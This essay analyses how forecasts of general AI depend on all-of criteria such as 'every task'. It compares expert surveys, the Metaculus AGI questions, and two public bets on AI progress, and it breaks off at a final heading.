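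It would also fit the experiments on compound events, in which people overestimated the chance that several events would all happen, and did so less when they could see the chance of each one. But thinking about examples doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because a respondent who has just named the hardest job to automate they can imagine may overestimate how long automating it will take.

The median of 2116 also obscures a split among respondents. Adamczewski finds that, for the years 2080 and 2100, answers about occupations cluster near 0% and near 100%, while answers about tasks are less polarised. A few people answered that the chance of all occupations being automated would never reach 50%. "Never" is a reasonable answer to an all-of question for anyone who can think of a single job that machines will never do better than people, but the median can't represent both that person's view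 and the view of someone who expects full automation by 2050.

Adamczewski treats the two versions as two wordings of one question and combines them with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073. He does this partly because readers otherwise pick the date they like. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. A combined date prevents this, but it hides how much the answer changes when people think about the last item, which a forecaster would want to know.

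### Checking the whole against its parts

Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 single tasks, such as writing a history essay or assembling LEGO. Those forecasts can be tested for consistency with the forecast for every task, because machines cannot do every task before they can do each one. The same holds for occupations. The test compares the forecasts only with each other, so it requires no knowledge of what AI has done since.

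The rule also applies to averaged forecasts. If each person gives "every task" no higher a chance than any one task, so does the average, and the averaged curve for "every task" can't reach 50% before the curve for any one task does.

| Milestone (2023 survey) | Years until a 50% chance | Consistent with 24 years for every task? |
|---|---|---|
| Wire a new house | 17 | Yes |
| Research and write a good machine-learning paper | 19 | Yes |
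| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | Yes |
| **Every task** | **24** | |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | No |
| Do a surgeon's job | Later than every task | No |
| Do an AI researcher's job | Later than every task | No |
| **Every occupation** | **93** | |

The date for AI to do every task is consistent with the dates for 38 of the 39 individual tasks, but it is earlier than the dates for the remaining task and two of the four occupations. The date for AI to do every occupation is later than all the others, so it is consistent with them.

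The failure on the unsolved problem is the least serious. The gap is only three years, and the forecasts could still be consistent. Machines could be better than every human mathematician without having solved a famous problem, because human mathematicians seldom solve one either. The forecast itself now looks too late, given the open questions that AI agents settled in the summer of 2026. The forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers can't be reconciled in this way, because each job has the same standard as the whole set, which is that machines do the work better and more cheaply than people.

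The 2016 survey has a much larger inconsistency. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports results by the region where respondents took their first degree. Those from Asia expected AI to be able to do every task in 30 years, but expected the automation of AI research to take 109. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and 124 years. The forecast for the hardest single task, proving publishable theorems, was narrowly consistent, at 43 years against 45 for every task.

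The answers about occupations in that survey are also slightly inconsistent. Respondents from Asia put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away but the automation of all occupations, which include AI researchers, only 104 years away. This group probably numbered about 30, so the five-year difference could easily be noise.

Even the passes are less reassuring than they look, because the 39 tasks are a small sample of everything people do, and the full set surely contains harder ones. Unless abilities arrive in a fixed order, the median date for completing the full set should be later still than the median for its hardest task. If that date is only two years after the one for proving publishable theorems, it leaves almost no time for anything harder than theorems.

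These comparisons are mostly between different people. Each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so each task has about 250 estimates. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so differences in who got which question could explain a gap of two or three years, but not a gap of decades. The blog Slate Star Codex (2017) concluded from the 2016 results that experts contradict each other "and quite often themselves". The gap between tasks and occupations shows that the group as a whole would give incompatible answers if everyone answered both questions as these respondents did. Because nobody answered both, it doesn't show that individual experts contradict themselves, how many would, or which of the two dates they would give up.

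The results also depend on how the question asks for probabilities. In 2023, people who named years expected a 50% chance that AI could do every task in 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published figure of 24 years combines the two. The median varies too much with the form of the question to resolve small inconsistencies.

### Whether respondents take "every" literally

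If they did, a milestone that requires only most tasks should get a much earlier date. Other surveys suggest otherwise. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked when a computer might do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, his AI experts gave a median of 2061, the same year that Grace's respondents gave in 2016 for every task. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The result did not differ significantly from the 2016 one.

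This comparison is rough because the surveys differ in respondents and dates, but Grace and colleagues' own data suggest the same thing. They asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level, and projected when it would get there. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, which is roughly when half the areas would reach human level. The date for every task was only five years later.

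The forecast date for AI doing every task doesn't move in step with the dates for individual tasks either. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved one year earlier on average. The date for publishable theorems, the latest of those 32, hardly changed. The date for every task can't move earlier unless the date for the last task does, so respondents presumably didn't work it out from their dates for individual tasks. They may have been answering a vaguer question, such as when AI will be generally better than people, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed many people's answer to that in 2023.

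### A panel from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, put a more detailed version of "every" to its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The panel includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets these conditions:

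- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Within each occupation, it does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition requires AI to do most of the tasks in every occupation it covers. An AI system could fail at a tenth of a lawyer's tasks and still qualify, but it couldn't leave out lawyers' work altogether. The definition also requires a single system to do all of this, which Grace's definitions do not.

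The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it, the experts' figures imply an overall chance of 50% by around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

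Many forecasts give much earlier dates than these surveys, and the word "every" in the survey questions is an obvious possible reason. Some of those forecasts concern much less than every occupation. For instance, the Automated Coder milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) covers only software engineering. Someone could consistently expect AI to take over coding in 2028 and the last desk job in 2050.

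Another of the panel's forecasts suggests how large this effect could be. Panellists predicted when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The experts' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, about 20 years before their forecasts for AGI. Because the same people made both forecasts, disagreement between groups can't explain the gap. But "every" explains only part of it, because AGI also requires better work than most professionals do, projects that last longer than a day, and a limit on cost. The 20 years is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of "every" than to an estimate of it.

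The word "every" can't fully explain late forecasts, because one survey that used it got much earlier dates. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. It used Grace's definition of high-level machine intelligence, which includes "every task", and half of the respondents expected such a system by 2030. That is 17 years before the 2023 survey's median for the same definition. It is also 20 years before the date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, even though their milestone leaves out physical work and lets an AI system miss a tenth of the tasks.

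The surveys also had different respondents. AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter, and three-quarters of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. These respondents may also have read "every task" more narrowly. Epoch AI says the definition seems to include robotics, but the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same question as covering every cognitive task.

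Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how fast people expect AI to improve. The institute's experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At least on this measure, progress was well ahead of the panel's expectations.

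The way the question resolves may also add some delay. The institute asked for the chance that more than half of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is partly about opinion. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, had objected to an earlier question of this kind because a forecast of what a panel will say isn't the same as a probability of the event. The institute reworded its report in response. The panel may take years to agree that AI has matched humans in the last occupation. It may also stop insisting on "every" and vote yes when only a few obscure occupations are left. The institute's own footnote describes the milestone as top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, a different condition that is looser in one respect.

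### Benchmark scores and the date for every task

If people with short and long forecasts disagreed mainly about the speed of progress, benchmark results would soon show who was right. AI Digest's survey made it possible to test whether they do, because respondents also predicted the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later.

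The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median forecast of all respondents was close to the actual score on some benchmarks (40% on FrontierMath, against 40.7%) and too low on others (62% on a cybersecurity test, against 82%).

Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the remaining work. It names views on this as a crucial difference between the forecasters Eli Lifland, who has a short timeline, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a timeline of several decades.

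An all-of milestone makes that position easy to hold. A benchmark measures one item or a few, usually ones on which AI is advancing fast, while the date for every task depends on the item on which AI advances slowest. Two people could agree on every benchmark score for 2025 and still give dates for "every task" that are decades apart, because only one of them thinks the last task will soon follow mathematics and coding. Forecasts of the tasks each person expects to come last would distinguish their views better, and of the surveys here only Grace's occupation version asks for such a forecast.

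## The Metaculus questions that require every test in one system

The surveys left each respondent to decide what "every" includes. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions that name the tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, listed four tests in January and asked when one AI system would pass them all. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed in August with four harder tests. By mid-2026, each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

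The tests in the weak question should be easy for a typical college-educated person, according to the text reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The tests in the general question need only be possible for some people, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. Both lists start with a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and try to tell it from a person.

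| | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
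| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve 90% of problems on the coding benchmark APPS at the first attempt |
| Action | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

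### What the single-system clause excludes

Both questions require a single system to pass every test. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weak question as resolved in spirit since 2020, when the language model GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 appeared. Together, the two programs covered language and games, but neither could do both, and the single-system requirement exists to exclude that kind of pairing.

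The weak question requires a "unified" system, which means one integrated enough to, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A bundle of specialist programs doesn't qualify. Under these rules, a developer could still train one network on the four tests and little else, and that network might be poor at all other tasks.

Because current models can write software, they also raise a problem that was remote in 2020. Suppose a model wrote and trained a small program that then explored all 24 rooms. The program would have played the game, but the model would have built it and could describe its progress. Whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether the model and the program count as one system.

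The general question used to have a stricter MMLU requirement. An article stored by Longterm Wiki, written when GPT-4o was current, gives it as at least 75% in every subject and an average of 90%. The copy from February 2026 requires only the average. A model that scored 60% in one subject and 95% in the other 56 would average about 94%, so it would fail the older requirement and meet the newer one. The newer version still requires a system to pass every test on the list.

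The two questions also differ in what counts as proof. For the weak question, developers can credibly state that their system meets the criteria instead of demonstrating it. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the general question, a single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the robot test, and Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

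### Unmet items and untested items

An all-of question can stay open for two easily confused reasons. An item may be *unmet*, meaning no AI system can do what it requires, or *untested*, meaning a system probably could but nobody has run the test in the required form.

Within about a year, the Montezuma's Revenge requirement seems to have gone from one that AI systems did not meet to one they have not been tested on. In an experiment from the time of GPT-5, seven AI agents had a week to complete as many computer games as possible and completed none (Binksmith, *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*). In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, taking about 112,000 steps (Cotra, *Hurtling through 2026*).

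The results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, are stronger evidence, because a model has to work out the rules as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Montezuma's Revenge, unlike ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon, demands precise timing. But the 100-hour limit counts game time at normal speed, so a slow model could presumably pause the game to think. The bigger obstacle may be that few people have a reason to pay for the attempt. At one decision per second, 100 hours is 360,000 decisions, more than three times the number of steps in the Pokémon run.

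Models have exceeded the percentile required by the SAT item since GPT-4 in 2023, and AI has since solved far harder Olympiad problems. But developers seldom publish their training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more SAT exams than the item's limit of fewer than ten. Read literally, the item may exclude a model that can do research mathematics. It also becomes harder to meet as training sets grow, although people usually assume that once AI meets a condition, it will keep meeting it.

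*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest item on the weak list because it is the only adversarial one. Part of the difficulty has little to do with ability. A judge can ask for help with something dangerous, and an ordinary chatbot will give itself away by refusing. Passing would probably require a version built to pose as a person, which a company might not want to make even if it could. The Winograd schemas are unlikely to keep the question open.

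The model car is the clearest unmet item on the general question's list. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and building the car requires them to fit small parts together in the right order. But progress in controlling robots has been fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the company's tests with a four-legged robot in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026). In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of the tasks by itself, and people working with it took 181 minutes to finish them. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Steering a robot dog requires much less dexterity than building a model car, so the result is better evidence of how fast robot control is improving than of how close robots are to building the car.

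Leading models had passed the 90% average on MMLU by 2024. The APPS item is harder to judge, because developers now prefer to report results on more difficult coding tests. It may be untested for the same reason as the Atari game, which is that developers have lost interest in such an old benchmark.

Forecasters need to treat unmet and untested items differently. Better models bring an unmet item closer, but an untested item also needs someone to run the test. If there is a 3% chance each month that somebody does, the median wait is just under two years. After two years without a test, the median remaining wait is the same, so the forecast date moves back by a month for every month that passes without one.

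The weak question has a rule that could partly offset the delay. It resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the judges decide later that the system qualifies. If a test in 2027 showed that a model announced in September 2026 could do everything on the list, the question might resolve to 2026. Somebody would have to test that model instead of its successor, and the judges would have to accept that the original announcement described its capabilities well enough.

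### How the forecasts have moved

The table shows the median date for each question at different times. The Decoder reported the figure for 2023, and the others are from Metaculus.

| When people forecast | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
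| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In July 2023, the weak question's median forecast was January 2026, which was two and a half years away and about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The median was just under two years away in July 2025 and two years away in June 2026. AI improved greatly over those three years, but the predicted date moved later by almost two and a half years.

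Forecasters waiting for somebody to run a test would produce roughly that pattern, but they may also have decided that some of the abilities were harder than they had thought. The general question's median moved later too, from April 2030 in Metaculus's February 2025 figures to February 2033 in its June 2026 figures. The robot requirement is a more likely explanation for that shift.

In the latest Metaculus figures, from about July 2026, the median date for the weak question was more than nine months earlier than in June, and the median for the general question was 27 months earlier. Both questions were still open. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. These figures probably predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

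The model-car test alone can't easily explain a shift of 27 months in a few weeks. Anthropic's robot results may have contributed, but some forecasters were probably reacting to general AI news and adjusting their own estimates of when AGI would arrive.

### What the date refers to

If forecasters do follow the text, the predicted date becomes a weaker measure of general ability as AI meets more of the items. It increasingly reflects when AI will meet the last item and how strictly the judges will read it. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, one trader explained a bet on "no" by citing the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system, neither of which concerns the overall level of AI.

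A separate forecast suggests that the game was only part of the obstacle. In November 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was that AI would learn the game in under 30 minutes by April 2026. At about the same time, the median for the full weak list was 18 months later, even though the list allows up to 100 hours to learn the game. Only 62 people had forecast on the game, and the two questions may set different standards of play. Still, the Turing test, the single-system clause and delays in testing could explain much of the gap.

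In Metaculus' July 2026 figures, the median forecast for the wait between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" system. This estimate is crude and probably too early, because the wait is very uncertain and far fewer people forecast it. Still, that order would make little sense if the general question measured only intelligence, and makes more sense if the question also depends on a robot.

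People still cite both dates as AGI forecasts. The Decoder described the weak question as predicting "weak human-like AI". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Metaculus' median of 2033 in a table of AGI timelines, beside predictions by Elon Musk and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model Ferrari, which Musk and Hassabis were not forecasting, so the table compares dates for different events.

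Critics can fairly call the general list both too strict and too lax. An AI that did all office work but couldn't control a robot would transform the economy without resolving the question. A system could also pass every test and still be unable to manage a project that takes a person months. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Very little play money is at stake, so the figure illustrates the objection but is weak evidence for it.

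The questions remain useful because their lists of tests are public and they have collected forecasts since 2020, so readers can see how expectations about nearly the same tests have changed over six years. The variety of tests also makes it harder for a narrow system to qualify, even if a developer could train for all four. These advantages depend on forecasters answering the question as written, and the change to the MMLU item shows that the wording is not completely fixed.

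A written list of criteria also makes it harder to establish AGI just by declaring it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The weak question does accept a statement from developers, but they have to say that their system meets the four criteria, not just that they believe AGI has arrived.

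## Two bets with different thresholds

The Metaculus questions require a system to pass every test on a list. Two public bets about AI have lower thresholds. In a bet from 2022, the side that expected slow progress would lose if any two of seven events happened. Another bet, which runs to the end of 2027, requires AI to be able to do eight of ten tasks.

### Any two of seven events

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI was three to seven years from becoming extremely dangerous at more than 30%. The forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026. They also offered a version with a January 1, 2030 deadline, at three to one in their favour.

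| Event | Barnett's view in hindsight | Status at the 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, the 57-subject exam | 80% is not a high standard | Unclear |
| A single training run uses more than 10³⁰ operations, or computing worth $1 billion | Existing trends would lead there | Unclear |
| AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of contest problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met, on reported scores |
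| AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS at the first attempt | Wrong programs can pass its tests | Unclear |
| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had heard | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Still thinks he was right | Almost certainly not met |
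| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Too low a bar | Apparently not met |

The list has no single-system clause, so the events could come from different systems.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett and Besiroglu would break even with a 50% chance of winning the first and a 25% chance of winning the second. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet but that the odds made it worthwhile. Later in 2022, after scores on MATH jumped, he put his chances at about the break-even level for each bet.

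### Conceding before the deadline

Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23. None of the seven events had clearly happened by the time Barnett conceded, but he had gone through the list and concluded that he would probably lose, given the trends on most items. He was also tired of people declaring victory early. One reader had argued that a planned British government supercomputer costing £900 million would meet the $1 billion condition, and Barnett explained that the bet counted the cost of one training run, not the cost of the machine. The notice of Besiroglu's concession gives no reason.

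MMLU was probably the item closest to being met when Barnett conceded. It is a nested "all", because it requires more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects. Some readers took GPT-4's average of 86.4% as proof that it had met the condition, but if every subject counts equally, a model could average 86.4% with as many as 38 subjects below 80%. Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had passed in all 57.

Errors in a test's answer key can also keep a model from meeting a nested "all" requirement. If more than a fifth of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 80% in that subject.

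By the deadline, AI had clearly met the Olympiad condition. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, the gold-medal standard, at the 2025 contest, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The contest has new problems every year, so it was easy to satisfy the rule that the questions must not be in the training data.

Developers had also reported scores above 90% on MATH since 2024. The bet excluded models that had trained on the test questions, and one commenter on the offer cited a 2024 paper as evidence that some models had done so. Another replied that the paper's altered problems might be harder because the original problems use numbers that are easy to work with. If the MATH scores count, two achievements in mathematics were enough to decide the bet. Otherwise the outcome would have depended on MMLU, APPS or the cost of training,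 and nobody had to rule on those after the concessions.

Traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the pair an 8% chance in February 2025, more than a year after both had conceded. For the 2030 version, Manifold showed 1.9% in September 2024. Barnett had commented that they would lose unless something odd happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the bet's benchmarks, so untested items could have prevented a loss.

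The two physical items are the clearest candidates for events that hadn't happened. The dishwashing robot must have an error rate below 1% and take no more than 120% of a person's time. Someone must also publish a video or report that lets others check both figures. Robots that fail at most household tasks are far from meeting these requirements. The driving item requires statistics from Tesla that include the mistakes a human driver prevented, and the company does not appear to have published them.

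Barnett still defends his forecast about the robot, but being right about it didn't help him. A two-of-seven milestone is reached when the second condition is met, so later conditions don't affect its date. If the threshold had been six, he and Besiroglu would have won, because AI could have met at most five conditions without the two physical ones.

### What the first bet could show

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to make their disagreement with the LessWrong post concrete. Barnett argued that all seven tasks would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps short of one. If he was right, completing fewer than two of them by 2026 would probably have meant that AGI was not close, and a win for his side would have been good evidence for his view.

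A loss for Barnett was much weaker evidence for the other side. AI can do well at contest mathematics and still be far from AGI, and when he offered the bet, Barnett said its conditions "fall well short of AGI". Some readers thought this made the bet misleading. One replied that giving even odds on such achievements by 2026 was already a forecast of fast progress. Barnett answered that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy.

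The odds were also a problem, because the post's claim was only that short timelines had a more than 30% chance. The 2026 bet was attractive only to people who thought two of the events more likely than not, and the 2030 bet only to people who were at least 75% sure, so someone could agree with the post and sensibly decline both.

People who expect a catastrophe have another reason to decline, because money they win in 2030 may be useless to them. One reader calculated that the 2030 version would tie up a taker's money for eight years for a return of 33%, less than an index fund would be expected to earn. The small number of takers is therefore poor evidence of how many people believed in short timelines. Barnett was surprised that so few accepted, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were bad.

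Losing the bet changed Barnett's forecasts by different amounts. Over about two years, his median date moved from around 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition. A reader argued that he should expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, because the bet had failed to refute the post. Barnett disagreed, partly because regulation or war could delay the effects of even very impressive software. The result is compatible with both positions because the bet did not test how soon economic change would follow benchmark scores.

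### Eight of ten tasks

The second bet, made on December 30, 2024, is between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks at three levels of difficulty. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise.

| Level | Tasks |
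|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately without spoilers |
| | Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
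| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays |
| | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries |
| | Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

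The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At these ten-to-one odds, an ordinary bettor in Brundage's position would need at least a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity. This makes the odds weaker evidence of what Brundage believes than they would be if winning let him keep his money. Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

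They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware or on robotics, which Brundage has followed less closely. This probably removed the tasks that AI would have mastered last. The 2022 bet included physical tasks, but its low threshold made them irrelevant.

A panel of judges whom both men must accept will decide the result. The judges can consult anyone and take months over their decision. They must consider whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can count even if no system has attempted it, perhaps because it has no commercial value. This rule avoids the delay that untested items can cause on Metaculus, but the judges may have to rule on something nobody has demonstrated.

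The bet also has a loose version of the single-system clause. Developers may adapt a system to each task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Taken literally, the rule doesn't exclude using eight separate systems for eight tasks, but doing so would clearly defeat its purpose. The judges may comment on how general the successful systems are.

### More than ten requirements

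Several of the ten tasks have multiple parts, all of which a system must pass. A system that wrote prize-worthy novels but dull history would fail the task about books. To pass the film task, a system has to follow the plot, laugh in the right places, avoid spoilers, invent nothing and explain the characters' motives.

The proof task has the most exact nested condition. A footnote suggests testing an AI system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to succeed on all 20. If the results were independent, a system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would pass the whole test only 36% of the time, and it would need about 96.6% per paper to have an even chance of passing. The footnote also makes the task easier by limiting it to proofs that rely on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or close to them.

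For Brundage to win, AI has to do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI has to do at least one of those three.

| Prize-level tasks AI can do | Others it must also do |
|---|---|
| None | Impossible |
| One | All seven |
| Two | Six of seven |
| Three | Five of seven |

If AI can do just one prize-level task, Brundage needs it to do all of the other seven, and he could lose the bet over a single missed joke or invented legal case.

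His chance of winning therefore can't be higher than the chance that AI will do at least one of the prize-level tasks. Anyone who gives him a 91% chance must be at least 91% sure that AI will be able to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays or Nobel-calibre discoveries by the end of 2027.

### Where the ten tasks stand

In early September 2026, Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, he still knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten, according to a comment that gleem reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

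*2025 in AI predictions*, by Taylor, gives a slightly higher count for the end of 2025. Taylor was checking Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by then, and she judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do any four of the ten. In the same collection, Brundage forecasts that AI will be clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, but he doesn't score the tasks.

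Both scores predate some of the most relevant results. The table combines them with later evidence on each task, up to late November 2026.

| Task | Evidence | Could AI do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Films | Visual perception still causes most of leading models' errors on easy questions | Unclear |
| Novels | Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this by the end of 2025 | Arguably |
| Biographies and obituaries | Marcus says models still make things up | Unclear |
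| Video games | GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize | Arguably |
| Legal briefs | Invented facts are again the main worry | Unclear |
| Code | AI systems can often complete huge software tasks if the results are easy to check | Arguably |
| Books | In August, AI still couldn't write an excellent ten-hour text adventure, a loosely related task | No sign yet |
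| Screenplays | In August, AI still couldn't make a short film fit for a festival, which is also only loosely related | No sign yet |
| Discoveries | An AI system and a mathematician proved the Riemann Hypothesis | Disputed |
| Proofs | The Riemann proof is in a form that computers can check | Arguably |

The evidence on code comes from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). This falls short of the bet's threshold, because the AI must succeed "reliably", not just often, and it may be hard to check a program against a non-expert's description. The evidence on games also falls short, because the task covers "almost any" new game and the environments in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most commercial games.

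The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers, bears on two tasks. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved it in November 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community has verified it.

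For the discovery task, the difficulty is the limit on human help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He adds that the proof has not yet yielded new techniques or concepts, which would count against calling it paradigm-shifting. He doesn't mention the bet, but his arguments would apply to it. By contrast, Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that beforehand people had named this problem more than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is a scientific discovery at all.

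The case is stronger for converting proofs. Marcus objects that the result depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. This is a good reason to doubt the same methods would work in business or biology, but it doesn't matter for this task, because the bet's test allows for such libraries. A system that can formalise a proof of this length can probably handle many published papers. Whether it could handle 20 out of 20 is less certain, because papers often leave out steps that readers can fill in.

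Marcus's count may also be stricter than the bet. He asks whether AI has succeeded at each task, while the judges decide whether it could succeed with a modest budget. The two counts could differ by several tasks even if everyone agreed on what AI had done so far.

### Who would win at five, eight and ten

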